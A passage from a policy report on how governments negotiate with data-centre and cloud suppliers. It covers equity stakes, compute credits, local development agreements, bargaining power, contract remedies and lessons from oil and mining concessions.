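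The department then gave up that position at Intel, the American chip maker. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433 million Intel shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make chips for the military. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and no governance or information rights, and would vote with the board on most matters. The deal also cancelled the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

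An oil state that takes equity normally wants to see the accounts. In this deal, the government gave up a claim that came with project figures and received shares that give it no more information than any small investor gets. By early 2026 the shares were trading at about twice what the government had paid. The legal basis is open to argument, because the Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees and does not mention buying shares.

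The stake also gives the state a financial interest in a company it regulates. Intel sells AI chips, and Trump said that the H200 approach would extend to it. The Commerce Department arranged the purchase, and BIS, which is part of the department, decides on Intel's export licences. If BIS refused Intel a large sale to China, or fined it for an unlawful one, the government's own shares would lose value. Outsiders cannot know whether this would influence officials, and the department has published no rule to keep the two roles apart. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how far export decisions may take such stakes into account.

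### Compute credits in place of cash

Cloud and AI companies often offer governments and universities credits for free use of their machines instead of money. In a Harvard Kennedy School negotiating guide for governors and mayors, Goetzel warns them not to mistake these credits for a real financial commitment. He cites OpenAI's $50 million research consortium with 15 academic institutions, where it was unclear how much of the sum was cash.

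A computing credit is worth only what the same computing would cost elsewhere. If a company gives a state $10 million in credits at a list price of $4 per GPU-hour, the state gets 2.5 million hours. If a competitor charges $2, the state could have bought those hours for $5 million. Providing them costs the donor even less if its machines would otherwise have been idle. Unlike the barrels that oil states sometimes take as royalties, which can be sold to any buyer, credits usually expire and cannot be resold.

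Credits are a private contract or gift, so they raise none of the legal problems of the chip charges, and they remain common. Their main drawback is that researchers and officials come to build their work around the donor's tools, which makes the donor harder to leave. Goetzel adds that companies use the data of researchers and cities to train their models. A royalty, by contrast, gives the state a reason to learn about the company.

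A state could use its credits to test the safety of large models, which takes a lot of computing power. But a public laboratory that tested a company's models on that company's free machines would depend on the company for the next year's tests. Goetzel recalls that officials who negotiated CHIPS subsidies spent much of their time pushing companies to go beyond gifts of technology and make commitments on research, training and suppliers.

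### What data centres pay their neighbours

Local governments in the United States also negotiate payments, usually in a development agreement that covers land, taxes and water as well. These agreements are ordinary contracts under state law, and few of them are public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten, nine of them obtained through public records requests.

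| Place | Payments to the community | Tax breaks in the agreement | Reporting and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18m over the life of the project | 70% rebate for 20 years, about $529m | Yearly certificate of jobs and wages |
| Festus, Missouri | $40m over ten years, plus $5m for a fire station | 75% to 100% of equipment tax for 25 years | No continuing duty on water or energy |
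| El Paso, Texas | None listed | 80% city property tax rebate, up to $550m with the county's share | One escorted inspection a year, and reports on completion and jobs |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20m, plus $250,000 for planning | None | Yearly report on energy use and sources |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16m | None allowed | Yearly reports on electricity, water, waste heat and noise |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110m | None | Limited to the recycled water system |

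Cedar Rapids gets $18 million for a community fund and gives about $529 million in tax breaks, though it expects to keep around $470 million in property tax over the same period. The federation advises that a fund should at least make up for the tax a place gives away.

Places that got more money did not reliably get more information. Frederick County obtained by far the most money in the table but very little reporting, while Lancaster and St. Louis got much less money but useful yearly figures. None of the three agreements includes tax breaks, so the sample does not support a rule linking tax breaks to reporting. The St. Louis terms may not be final. The federation does not compare terms on who uses the computers or what for. A town's main worries are noise, water and electricity bills, and it would need expert help to ask about anything else.

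The Dalles, Oregon, seems to have secured money from data centre developers instead of information. According to *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the city made developers pay for upgrades to its water system, and officials said that data centre revenue had held the 2025 rise in water rates to 7% instead of 35%. But the amount of water was blacked out of the published agreements as a trade secret, so residents could not check whether the benefit they saw on their bills was a fair price for it.

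Payments can also limit a local government's freedom to act later. Festus receives its $40 million only if the developer gets its tax break, so a council that reconsidered the break would lose the money. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer will pay the county sheriff's department $45 million over 15 years, and the department may come to rely on the money.

In return for $110 million, Frederick County agreed to freeze its zoning laws for the project during construction. Any regulatory action by the county that restricts the use of the site automatically puts it in breach and pauses the developer's own deadlines. Oil and mining companies ask for the same protection, known as a stabilisation clause, and Wells urges governments to resist it. If they must agree, he advises them to charge for it, limit it in time, and confine it to taxes and fees so that they can still pass new rules on safety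 and the environment. Frederick County charged for its clause and limited it in time, but did not confine it to taxes and fees. DeKalb, Illinois, gave away more, because ordinances it passes after approving the project bind the developer only if the developer accepts them.

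## Bargaining power and enforcement after signature

Developers ask counties to freeze their laws because they expect to lose bargaining power once they have built. When a ministry rents cloud services, the government is the side that risks losing bargaining power. The ministry can choose among several suppliers before it signs, but a few years later its files, software and staff may all depend on one of them.

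### What each side can withhold

A state can withhold orders, a grid connection, a permit, a subsidy or permission to export. A supplier can sell scarce chips to other customers, build in another country, or count on the state finding it too expensive to switch suppliers. The strength of each threat depends on what the other side would do instead.

Government orders probably give states less bargaining power than ministers think. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion to its gigafactories, slightly more than Nvidia's data centre business sold per day last summer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at some $670 billion. While chips are scarce, a supplier that loses a government order of ordinary size can sell the chips to another waiting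 customer.

A grid connection is much harder to replace. The Carnegie study lists waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and under three in Malaysia. Export permission gives a state even more bargaining power, but very few states can offer it. Nvidia was willing to hand over 15% of its Chinese sales to get it back.

### The price of a year

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner over that time. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose in different circumstances.

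| Change to the American site | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Opens three months late | $178m |
| Opens six months late | $353m |
| Opens a year late | $543m |
| Opens 18 months late | $877m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| State tax breaks disappear | $338m |

The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A year's delay costs the owner far less than twelve times that, because most of the revenue is only postponed. The owner still loses money, because later revenue is worth less and some of the capital sits idle in the meantime.

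Suppose a host can connect a site in two years and the developer's best alternative would take three. If the American figures apply, the developer gains about $543 million by choosing the host, and should accept any terms that cost it less. Ten full-time staff to keep usage records and receive inspectors, at $300,000 each a year, would cost $36 million over twelve years. The host could also ask for free computing time. At opening prices, 1% of the site's capacity brings in about $24 million a year, so half of the $543 million would pay for a 2% share for more than five years. After both concessions, the developer would still be over $230 million better off than at the slower site.

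If a third country offered a connection in 27 months, the host's advantage would shrink to three months, worth $178 million. The developer would then refuse the demand for free computing time, but it could still afford the records and the inspectors. Reporting and audit terms are cheap to comply with, so they should survive competition between hosts better than demands for money.

That holds only if the developer's customers don't mind the reports. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the site. If a fall in revenue has a proportional effect, a host whose disclosure rules drove away customers worth 5% of revenue would cost the developer about $850 million, more than it gained from the earlier opening. A host would be wise to offer strict confidentiality in exchange for detailed reports.

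The model's conclusions are tentative, because much of the relevant information is proprietary and the assumptions are contestable. The host must also be able to save developers the year it promises. Large transformers now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and officials cannot speed up delivery by granting permits. Developers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines, which takes one to two years in the United States. This costs more than grid power and is usually temporary, and the turbines need permits too.

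Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast lanes for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades or making tax commitments. Usage reporting is not on their list, but a government could add it at little cost to the developer.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A host that connects a site has handed over what the developer wanted. In mining, by contrast, hosts usually gained bargaining power at that point. Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing bargain" in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*.

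A company that can choose among several countries will build a mine only if it expects to recover the cost, so the host has to offer generous terms. If the mine will earn $300 million a year, cost $100 million a year to run, and need to leave the company another $150 million a year to justify the investment, the host can ask for at most $50 million a year. Once the company has sunk the shafts and laid the railway, it cannot take them away. It will go on mining for anything above its running costs, so the host can now demand almost $200 million a year. Vernon imagined host governments asking a company that had already arrived, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*, a review of Vernon's work).

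*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) gives two more reasons why the host's attitude hardens. The investment may turn out much more profitable than expected, and local firms may learn enough to take it over. The theory seemed to explain the nationalisations of the early 1970s. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) finds that governments have seized foreign investments more often in mining and petroleum than those sectors' share of the economy would suggest.

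Companies learned to protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government. The theory did much worse outside natural resources. Several studies that Eden and colleagues review found that manufacturers, especially in high technology, kept their bargaining power because the host country always wanted their next product.

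### Hosting a data centre

A data centre's building, power supply and cooling are fixed in place, like a mine. Its chips and other IT equipment are more like those of a high-technology factory, because they wear out or become outdated within a few years and can be trucked away. Bank of America estimates that this equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of a current data centre.

The table uses the example of a site that cost $4 billion, including $3.2 billion for IT equipment. It spreads the equipment cost over four years and the rest over fifteen, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues do in one of their calculations.

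| Time since opening | IT cost not yet recovered | Other cost not yet recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $3.20bn | $0.80bn | $4.00bn |
| Two years | $1.60bn | $0.69bn | $2.29bn |
| Four years, before new chips | $0 | $0.59bn | $0.59bn |
| Four years, after new chips | $3.20bn | $0.59bn | $3.79bn |

The owner of the chips has the most to lose just after they arrive and the least just before it replaces them. A mining state holds the ore throughout, but a state that hosts a data centre has to persuade the owner to reinvest every few years, and a dissatisfied owner can put the next generation of chips in another country.

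The host still has the grid connection. If a new site elsewhere would take three years, the owner will accept many demands to keep the old one. So a host probably does gain power after construction, as predicted, but the gain is smaller than in mining and rises and falls over time. It would make sense for the contract to require a review of the reporting and safety terms each time the chips are replaced, when each side needs something from the other. A host could also connect the site in stages, supplying the second 50 megawatts only if the first passes inspection.

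The study for Carnegie makes the more modest claim, which seems safe, that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. However, Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, warn that investment treaties now shield companies that don't want to renegotiate, and conclude that governments must get the first contract right. Treaties generally leave more room for reasonable regulation that applies to all companies than for a special levy on one foreign firm, so a government that has to add terms after signing is legally safer with a reporting law than with a new royalty.

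### Renting from a cloud provider

When a state rents cloud services, the state makes the sunk investment. Its officials learn the provider's tools, and contractors write software for those tools. The provider can rent almost everything it has built to somebody else. Mexico was in a similar position with foreign car makers, according to a study that Eden and colleagues cite. The government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the market, and grew weaker as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on those companies.

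FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, which it granted largely because agencies already depended on the product, is the clearest American example. A broader picture comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress and interviewed senior officials at 24 agencies. According to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), they most often reported these problems:

| Problem with buying cloud services | Agencies, of 24 |
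|---|---|
| Controlling costs meant changing how they managed IT | 17 |
| Conflicting federal guidance on software | 17 |
| Outdated procurement regulations | 15 |
| Difficulty obtaining authorised services | 15 |
| Technical problems in using several providers, such as making them work together | 11 |
| Too few resources to hire cloud staff | 10 |

These are officials' own accounts, and the survey did not measure how hard it would be to leave a provider. But the accounts describe a customer in a poor position to bargain. The government planned to spend about $140 billion on IT in fiscal year 2025, but GAO judged the federal contract data too imprecise to work out how much went on the cloud. A buyer that doesn't know how much it buys will struggle to negotiate a volume discount, let alone an audit right in return for volume. The procurement rules still don't define cloud computing, even after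 the Trump administration overhauled them in 2025.

GAO suggested that Congress require updated definitions and made three recommendations to other bodies. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the one on conflicting guidance. The council of federal chief information officers did not comment. The General Services Administration, which a March 2025 executive order had put in charge of centralising federal purchasing, disagreed with the recommendation addressed to it.

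The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry in October 2023 that examined lock-in. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, it found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power, and that data transfer fees and services that don't work well together make it hard for customers to switch or use several clouds. At an earlier stage, the CMA estimated that more effective competition could save customers over £400 million a year, according to Travers Smith's *Cloud services* (2025).

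The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records a July 2025 recommendation to consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose rules of conduct on them. The CMA's board decided against making this a priority. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains that the board pointed to changes the two companies had already made. On 31 March 2026 the CMA accepted commitments from the companies, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes as non-binding. According to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Microsoft extended free data transfer for departing British customers to traffic over its own private network, and Amazon extended it to customers who switch a service without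 leaving altogether.

The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reported that by October both had also started connecting their data centres with rivals', beginning with Google's. The CMA said that barriers remained and did not rule out a formal cloud investigation. It instead proposed the designation for Microsoft's business software, where it found that the company's strength comes from the barriers to switching. It may look into how far Microsoft's licences restrict the clouds on which customers can run its software. The consultation recorded in the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and a final decision is due by February 2027.

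So the threat of designation won real concessions without anybody carrying it out, but they cover the cheapest part of leaving a provider. Suppose a ministry pays a provider $20 million a year and would have to spend $15 million on rewriting software, retraining staff and running two systems side by side to move. Over a three-year renewal, the provider can charge up to $5 million a year, or 25%, more than a rival before moving would save the ministry money. Transferring five petabytes of data at a list price of five cents a gigabyte would add $250,000, so free transfer, whether by voluntary commitment or under the EU's switching rules, lowers the cost of leaving by less than 2%.

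Governments make some of this worse themselves. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller cloud companies consistently described public procurement as a barrier, and that some complained that contracts were not fairly put out to tender. A government can most easily obtain audit rights, exit help and a price cap while a competitor is still bidding, which is when Israel got its unusual terms for Nimbus.

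### Which remedies a supplier has reason to fear

After signing, the state has to rely on its remedies. A supplier will take a threat to use one seriously if it believes the state would be better off carrying out the threat than dropping it, which is not the case for many of the remedies in compute contracts.

Service credits are easy to claim because the contract fixes the sum in advance and the customer doesn't have to prove a loss. They are also small. Under Amazon's standard terms for rented servers, a customer can claim back 10% of the month's charge if availability in a region falls below 99.99%, 30% below 99%, and all of it below 95%. An outage of 15 hours in a 31-day month means about 98% availability, so a customer paying $2 million a month would get $600,000 off a later bill. Standard terms usually make the credit the only compensation, however much the outage cost. The credits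 cover only downtime, so a provider that turned away an inspector would owe nothing unless the state had negotiated a credit for that.

A state can sometimes get cash from a supplier whose service fails. In August 2010 a storage failure at a data centre that Northrop Grumman ran for Virginia cut off 26 state agencies, and for about a week drivers could not renew their licences. Northrop agreed to pay the state almost $5 million, roughly 2% of a year's fees under its contract.

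Withholding payment hurts a supplier more, and it can work even when the state cannot replace that supplier. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35 fighters for a year because a hardware and software upgrade was not ready. When it started accepting them again in July 2024, it held back about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed Martin finished the work. A threat to cancel the F-35 would not have been credible, but the Pentagon could plausibly have kept the money. This method requires a payment that falls due after a test, as in the EU's gigafactory tender. Withholding payment for an ordinary cloud subscription is much riskier, because the provider can suspend the account.

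A state's threat to terminate a contract is most credible early on and becomes less so each year. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, a cloud contract with Microsoft worth up to $10 billion. Amazon had challenged the award and a court had stopped the work, so the department had moved very little and lost little by starting again with several providers. The Pentagon cancelled for convenience, without accusing Microsoft of breach. A state that terminates for breach has to prove it. The British Home Office ended Raytheon's contract for a border control system in 2010, complaining of missed milestones. Four years later, an arbitration tribunal found that officials had reached the decision in a flawed way and awarded Raytheon £224 million. A court set the award aside, and the government settled for £150 million. Good audit records would not have guaranteed a better result, but a state that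 has never used its audit right has very little evidence to give a tribunal.

A government may go further and exclude the company from other work, as the Pentagon tried to do by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Doing so also frightens other suppliers, including ones the government wants to attract.

A state's power to enforce the conditions of a subsidy depends mostly on whether it has already paid. General Motors received more than $60 million in tax credits from Ohio for its Lordstown car plant, then closed the plant years earlier than it had promised. The state made the company repay $28 million and spend another $12 million in the area. Wisconsin did better with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. It had promised credits worth almost $3 billion for a giant screen factory, but only after Foxconn had invested and hired. In 2020 the state refused to pay because Foxconn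 had built something much smaller and hired too few people, and a new deal the next year cut the maximum to $80 million. Local governments had spent heavily on land and roads in advance and could not recover the money. Microsoft later bought part of the land for an AI data centre.

Cedar Rapids and El Paso pay their data centre tax breaks as rebates over many years, so they could do what Wisconsin did, but they would have to tie the rebate to more than jobs and investment. A developer might not believe a threat to withhold $26 million a year over a missing usage report, because the penalty would be so disproportionate. Cutting the rebate by 2%, about half a million dollars, for each late report would be a more believable threat.

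The False Claims Act gives the United States a remedy that most countries lack. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. An insider who reports it can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The threat is credible even if the agency depends on the supplier, because the Justice Department brings or takes over the case and the whistleblower has a strong financial reason to pursue it. In September 2023 Verizon paid $4.1 million to settle allegations that an internet security service it sold to federal agencies had lacked some required controls. Verizon received credit in the settlement for reporting the problem itself.

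The Act punishes false statements, so it works only if the contract makes the supplier state something specific. Microsoft's plan for "Escorted Access" did not mention engineers in China, so a prosecutor would have had to argue that the omission made the plan misleading. If the contract had required a signed yearly list of the countries from which anyone directs work on the system, leaving out China would have been much more clearly false. Usage reports and the written assurances that contractors now collect under the GSA's AI clause need to be specific for the same reason.

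Losing an export licence can end a supplier's business in a market. This is the most powerful remedy, but it is awkward to use because the licensor's own companies lose the sales. BIS found a compromise with Seagate, an American hard drive maker that had shipped millions of drives to Huawei without a licence. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in instalments over five years and to undergo compliance audits. BIS also issued an order denying the company export privileges, but suspended it for as long as Seagate kept to the terms, which preserved the threat without shutting down a large American manufacturer. A similar suspended penalty would suit a data centre that has failed an inspection but serves thousands of innocent customers.

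### Small states and joint purchasing

Small states have few of these remedies. A supplier can do without the business of a country of two million people, and it would have far more money than the country to spend on arbitration. If the supplier withdrew, the state would probably suffer more than the supplier.

Small states can do better as hosts. Finland, with under six million people, ranks third of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, behind the Emirates and the United States, partly because of its fast permits and plentiful wind power. But a small host also takes a bigger risk. A single 100-megawatt site would use about 6% of Estonia's peak electricity demand, and if the owner left when its chips wore out, Estonian customers would be paying for unneeded lines and substations. A deposit, or a minimum payment for reserved power like Malaysia's, protects customers from part of that cost.

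Neighbours also undercut each other. Vernon wrote about "locational tournaments", in which governments compete to attract the same plant. If Estonia and Latvia could both connect a site in two years, the developer would lose nothing by refusing either country's terms, and the country with fewer demands would win. The two could agree to require the same usage reports and inspection rights before connecting any large site. The Carnegie study proposes common transparency and incident-reporting standards among democracies, and suggests that a bloc hosting even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could do real damage by taking that share offline. Each member would be tempted to make a quiet exception for a $4 billion investment, so the agreement would need to cover something the others could easily see, such as published connection terms.

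Small states can also buy together. GÉANT, the organisation that links Europe's research networks, runs joint cloud tenders for universities in about 40 countries, so a university in Malta can buy on terms that no provider would have negotiated with it alone. The EU and eleven countries, including Iceland and Estonia, share the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and each country gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. This gives the countries a claim on the machine itself and a say in how its operator runs it, which a discount on rented chips would not.

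The EU's vaccine contracts show how joint buying works when a supplier fails to deliver something scarce. AstraZeneca had promised "best reasonable efforts" to supply the EU's members with 300 million doses, but in the first quarter of 2021 it delivered about 30 million of the expected 120 million. The Commission sued on behalf of all 27 members. In June a Brussels judge found that the company had not made its best efforts, because it had kept the output of a British plant for the United Kingdom. The judge ordered it to deliver 50 million more doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. This was less than the Commission had asked for, but a small member such as Malta is unlikely to have won as much alone.

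The ruling also suggests that the "best-efforts" promise of large blocks of chips in the EU's gigafactory tender might be hard to enforce without the operator's records. The judge could enforce a vague term because the company's production at each plant was known. To show that an operator had held idle chips for a commercial customer, a state would need the operator's scheduling records, and it would have to secure the right to see them before signing. Joint buyers must first agree on such demands among themselves, which takes time. In a market where a year's delay can cost half a billion dollars, the supplier may have sold the chips by then.

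## Which parts of oil and mining contracts work for computing power, and which fail

Oil and mining states have had about a century to learn which records and rights to demand before signing. A government drafting its first data centre agreement could save itself trouble by copying them. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The state owns something the company needs.
2. The state can watch the meter that counts the output.
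3. The output has most of its value at that meter.
4. The asset cannot leave the country.
5. The asset keeps its worth for as long as the contract runs.

If all five conditions hold, the state can charge for each unit, check the company's books and enforce its terms for decades. A typical oilfield meets them fairly well, while computing power meets them less well. The results for computing power also differ between a state that hosts a data centre and one that rents compute from abroad.

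| Premise | Oilfield | Data centre on the state's soil | Compute rented from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns what the company needs | Yes, the oil | Partly: land, water, grid access | No, the state only brings money |
| The state can watch the meter | Yes, at the export terminal | For electricity and water, not for chip-hours | No |
| The value arises at the meter | Mostly | Often in another country | In another country |
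| The asset cannot leave | Yes | The building stays, chips and jobs can go | It was never there |
| The asset keeps its worth | Usually | The grid connection does, the chips do not | No |

### What a host owns and what it can count

Data centre companies can choose between countries more freely than mining companies, which have to go where the ore is. Argentina is trying to attract data centres with a regime it first used for mines. Its 2024 scheme for large investments, RIGI, offers 30 years of stable taxes, and elDiarioAR's *Súper RIGI* reports that 34 of the scheme's 40 applications came from mining, oil and gas. President Milei's government now wants to offer better terms to projects of at least $1 billion in new industries, including AI, through a bill also known as Súper RIGI.

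DLA Piper's *Súper RIGI* (2026) points out that provinces will have to compete for data centres in a way they did not for mines, because geology doesn't determine where data centres are built. Under the bill, a province that takes part must waive all royalties and cap its turnover tax at 0.5%, which in effect gives up the main resource payment before bargaining starts. These concessions may still not be enough to attract data centres. OpenAI and an Argentine energy company signed a letter of intent for a large one, but nobody had applied to put the project under the existing scheme by late May, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026).

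Oil states can also reject a poor offer and wait, because they still have the oil. CONNEX describes royalties as compensation for the loss of a finite resource. Computing time, by contrast, is lost if nobody uses it. If a ministry has reserved 4,000 chips at $2 an hour and leaves them idle for a month while it argues about inspections, it loses almost $6 million of computing. It should therefore settle the inspection terms before the reservation starts. For a state that hosts data centres, the closest equivalent to a finite resource is cooling water from an aquifer that refills slowly.

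*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls compute "trivial to meter and to deny". This is true for whoever runs the machines. Officials at an oil terminal can seal and calibrate the flow meter themselves, but the supplier's own software records chip-hours. The host state can meter electricity, but the amount of computing per kilowatt-hour varies by chip. Based on the scores in the EU's gigafactory tender and the chips' rated power, Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as much computing per kilowatt-hour as an H100, so replacing H100s with B200s would cut an electricity levy by more than half per unit of computing.

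Even an accurate count of chip-hours would reveal little about danger, so a security ministry also has to know what they were used for. Resource contracts have no term for this because their drafters never had to care what the buyer did with the oil. The number of barrels that left the terminal and their price give a finance ministry most of the information it needs.

### Where the value goes, and how long it lasts

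Oil has a public price at the terminal, but computing often has no public price at the data centre, because the company that runs the site is also its customer. India's tax rules account for this. The Indian Express' *Cloud giants cheer Budget 2026 proposal for tax-free ride* (2026) describes a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. If the data centre belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax authorities will accept a margin of 15% over its costs.

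Outlook Business' *India's 2047 Data Centre Tax Break Will Draw Global Cloud Giants* gives the example of a site with operating costs of ₹100 crore (1 billion rupees), which can bill its foreign parent ₹115 crore without scrutiny. India can then tax a profit of ₹15 crore. If the parent sold the same computing to customers abroad for ₹300 crore, India could not tax the other ₹185 crore. India presumably thinks the construction, jobs and capacity are worth it, but it is asking for little else. The government could have asked for usage reports when approving each foreign company and data centre, but in August it proposed to drop those separate approvals. IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that the industry body Nasscom welcomed this. Nasscom had also argued against using the scheme to impose conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing.

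Computing work can leave a country while the hardware stays. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips in Johor and 10,000 in Jakarta, each site is 70% busy, and Malaysia introduces a royalty of 10 cents per chip-hour used. By moving the work of 3,000 chips to Jakarta overnight, the operator could avoid 43% of the royalty, about $2.6 million a year. This is easiest for training, since no user is waiting for a reply. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) warns that investment in such "location agnostic" facilities may go to countries with lighter rules.

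Chips also lose value much faster than a mine does. Clifford Chance reports that customers and suppliers are moving towards capacity reservations and performance-based payment, partly because the hardware changes so often. Buildings can become outdated too, and the International Bar Association's *Pop goes the compute?* warns that tenants may not renew their leases on sites that no longer meet their needs. A hall that cannot cool the next generation of chips is still fixed in place, but it no longer gives the host much leverage.

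### What the history of oil concessions adds

The history of oil can be useful even where the economics differ. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the American and British oil companies that worked in the Middle East before nationalisation with the companies that now sell governments "sovereign" AI. It draws on historians' accounts of the oil companies, Nvidia's blog posts about sovereign AI from 2019 to 2025, and material from the big cloud companies and several model developers.

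Aramco, then American-owned, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the nation, much as Nvidia does now. A parallel from Iran is more useful for drafting contracts. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, answered political disputes over oil with royalty formulas. The two sides could then argue about the numbers, and they stopped negotiating over who should control the oil.

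Something similar could happen with compute. The EU's gigafactory tender has an elaborate formula for the hourly price but promises public bodies large blocks of chips only on a "best-efforts" basis. A negotiator who spent a month improving the formula might get a lower price but still not enough chips to train a model.

The other lesson is that better terms can leave a state with little control. New forms of contract in the 1970s gave oil states more authority on paper, but without access to company operations and the skill to scrutinise them, they risked having only "token authority", in the words of a source that Yew and colleagues quote. The companies had mostly trained local people to run particular machines, and research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see the same risk in Nvidia's training programmes, which have reached more than 100,000 developers in India. They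 also point to NeMo, Nvidia's open-source software for building models, which needs a licence for production use that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Oil companies pay the state for each barrel, but a state using NeMo in production on 4,000 chips would pay Nvidia $18 million a year at that price.

Yew and colleagues admit that this reversal limits the comparison. Oil companies came for something the host already had, while AI companies come to sell. Oil also has to be extracted where it lies, whereas companies present AI as something any country can develop at home. The researchers reply that the sales pitch can hide what the companies take away, such as data and energy. They do not offer a model contract, and their evidence about AI consists largely of companies' public statements, which show what suppliers promise but much less about how much control the signed contracts leave with the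 state. The lesson about token authority still holds despite these limits, since it does not depend on who owns the resource. The Pentagon's unused right to question Microsoft's escorts is a good example of such authority.

### Land, power and water

The resource model still has a good case, because data centres use land, electricity and water, and states have long known how to bargain over these. Jacob Hochard and Caden Bogus, resource economists at the University of Wyoming, write in Issues in Science and Technology that data centres have become tests of whether local governments can negotiate "the physical terms of the AI economy". Their best example is a tariff that Black Hills Energy, a local power company, developed with Microsoft. Under it, very large customers bring or pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. In the original arrangement, the utility could also draw on Microsoft's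 backup generators when demand was high.

The newsletter Polimetrics, in *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, suggests severance taxes, which American states charge on oil, gas and coal as they leave the ground. It also points to Alaska, which puts part of its oil royalties into a fund that was worth $80.5 billion in mid-2024 and paid every qualifying resident $1,702 that year.

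The state or its utility controls a data centre's grid connection, can read its power and water meters, and keeps the connection when the chips are removed. A severance tax would need a different justification than it has for oil, because states charge it on a resource that runs out, and wind power is renewable. A better reason to charge a data centre is that it occupies scarce grid capacity while others wait years for a connection. A fund like Alaska's, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, may also suit a data centre, but because a town's income from the site could end when the owner decides not to buy new chips.

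A host could get good terms on power and water without learning who was using the chips. In Australia, Senator David Pocock has compared the arrival of foreign data centres with the country's poor bargain over natural gas. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney agrees that Australians deserve a fair return. But he argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty* that "the gas analogy only goes so far", because AI also affects work, education and public debate. He wants independent audits, reserved capacity for hospitals and universities, and public reports on how operators allocate compute. Gas contracts would be a poor model for wording the reporting requirement, but the host's control over the grid can still help it obtain all three.

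### Six clauses

The table gives a verdict on six common clauses in resource contracts.

| Clause | For a state hosting a data centre | For a state renting from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty per unit | Fails for chip-hours, works for grid capacity and water | Fails, as the state has nothing to charge for |
| Cost audit | Works if it also covers chips and hours | Useful only if the price depends on the supplier's costs |
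| Stabilisation | Needs to be short and limited to taxes | Useful in reverse: the state wants the supplier's terms frozen |
| Local content | Fails for chips, works for skills and research | Can require support staff in the country |
| Third-party access | Works for substations and fibre, but needs a fixed share for chips | Works as a right to pass unused hours to other public bodies |
| Publication of the contract | Works | Works, except for security details |

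#### Royalties and cost audits

A royalty on chip-hours depends on the supplier's own count, and the supplier can avoid the royalty by shifting the work elsewhere. The payments would also shrink as the chips aged. Many mining states now use a sliding scale, which raises the royalty rate when prices rise. CONNEX gives the example of a mine producing 400,000 tonnes of copper a year. A flat 5% royalty would have brought in $120 million in 2019 and $185 million in 2021, when copper prices were much higher. A scale running from 3% to 8% would have brought in about $70 million in 2019 and $300 million in 2021.

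A sliding royalty is attractive for copper because the price can boom, but the price of an hour on a particular chip usually falls. If an hour sold for $4 in the chip's first year and $1 in its fourth, a 5% royalty would fall from 20 cents to 5 cents an hour, and the sliding royalty from 32 cents to 3 cents. A yearly charge for each megawatt of grid capacity the site reserves would avoid these problems. At $50,000 a megawatt, the owner of a 100-megawatt site would pay $5 million a year however busy the chips were, and moving jobs to Jakarta would not reduce the charge.

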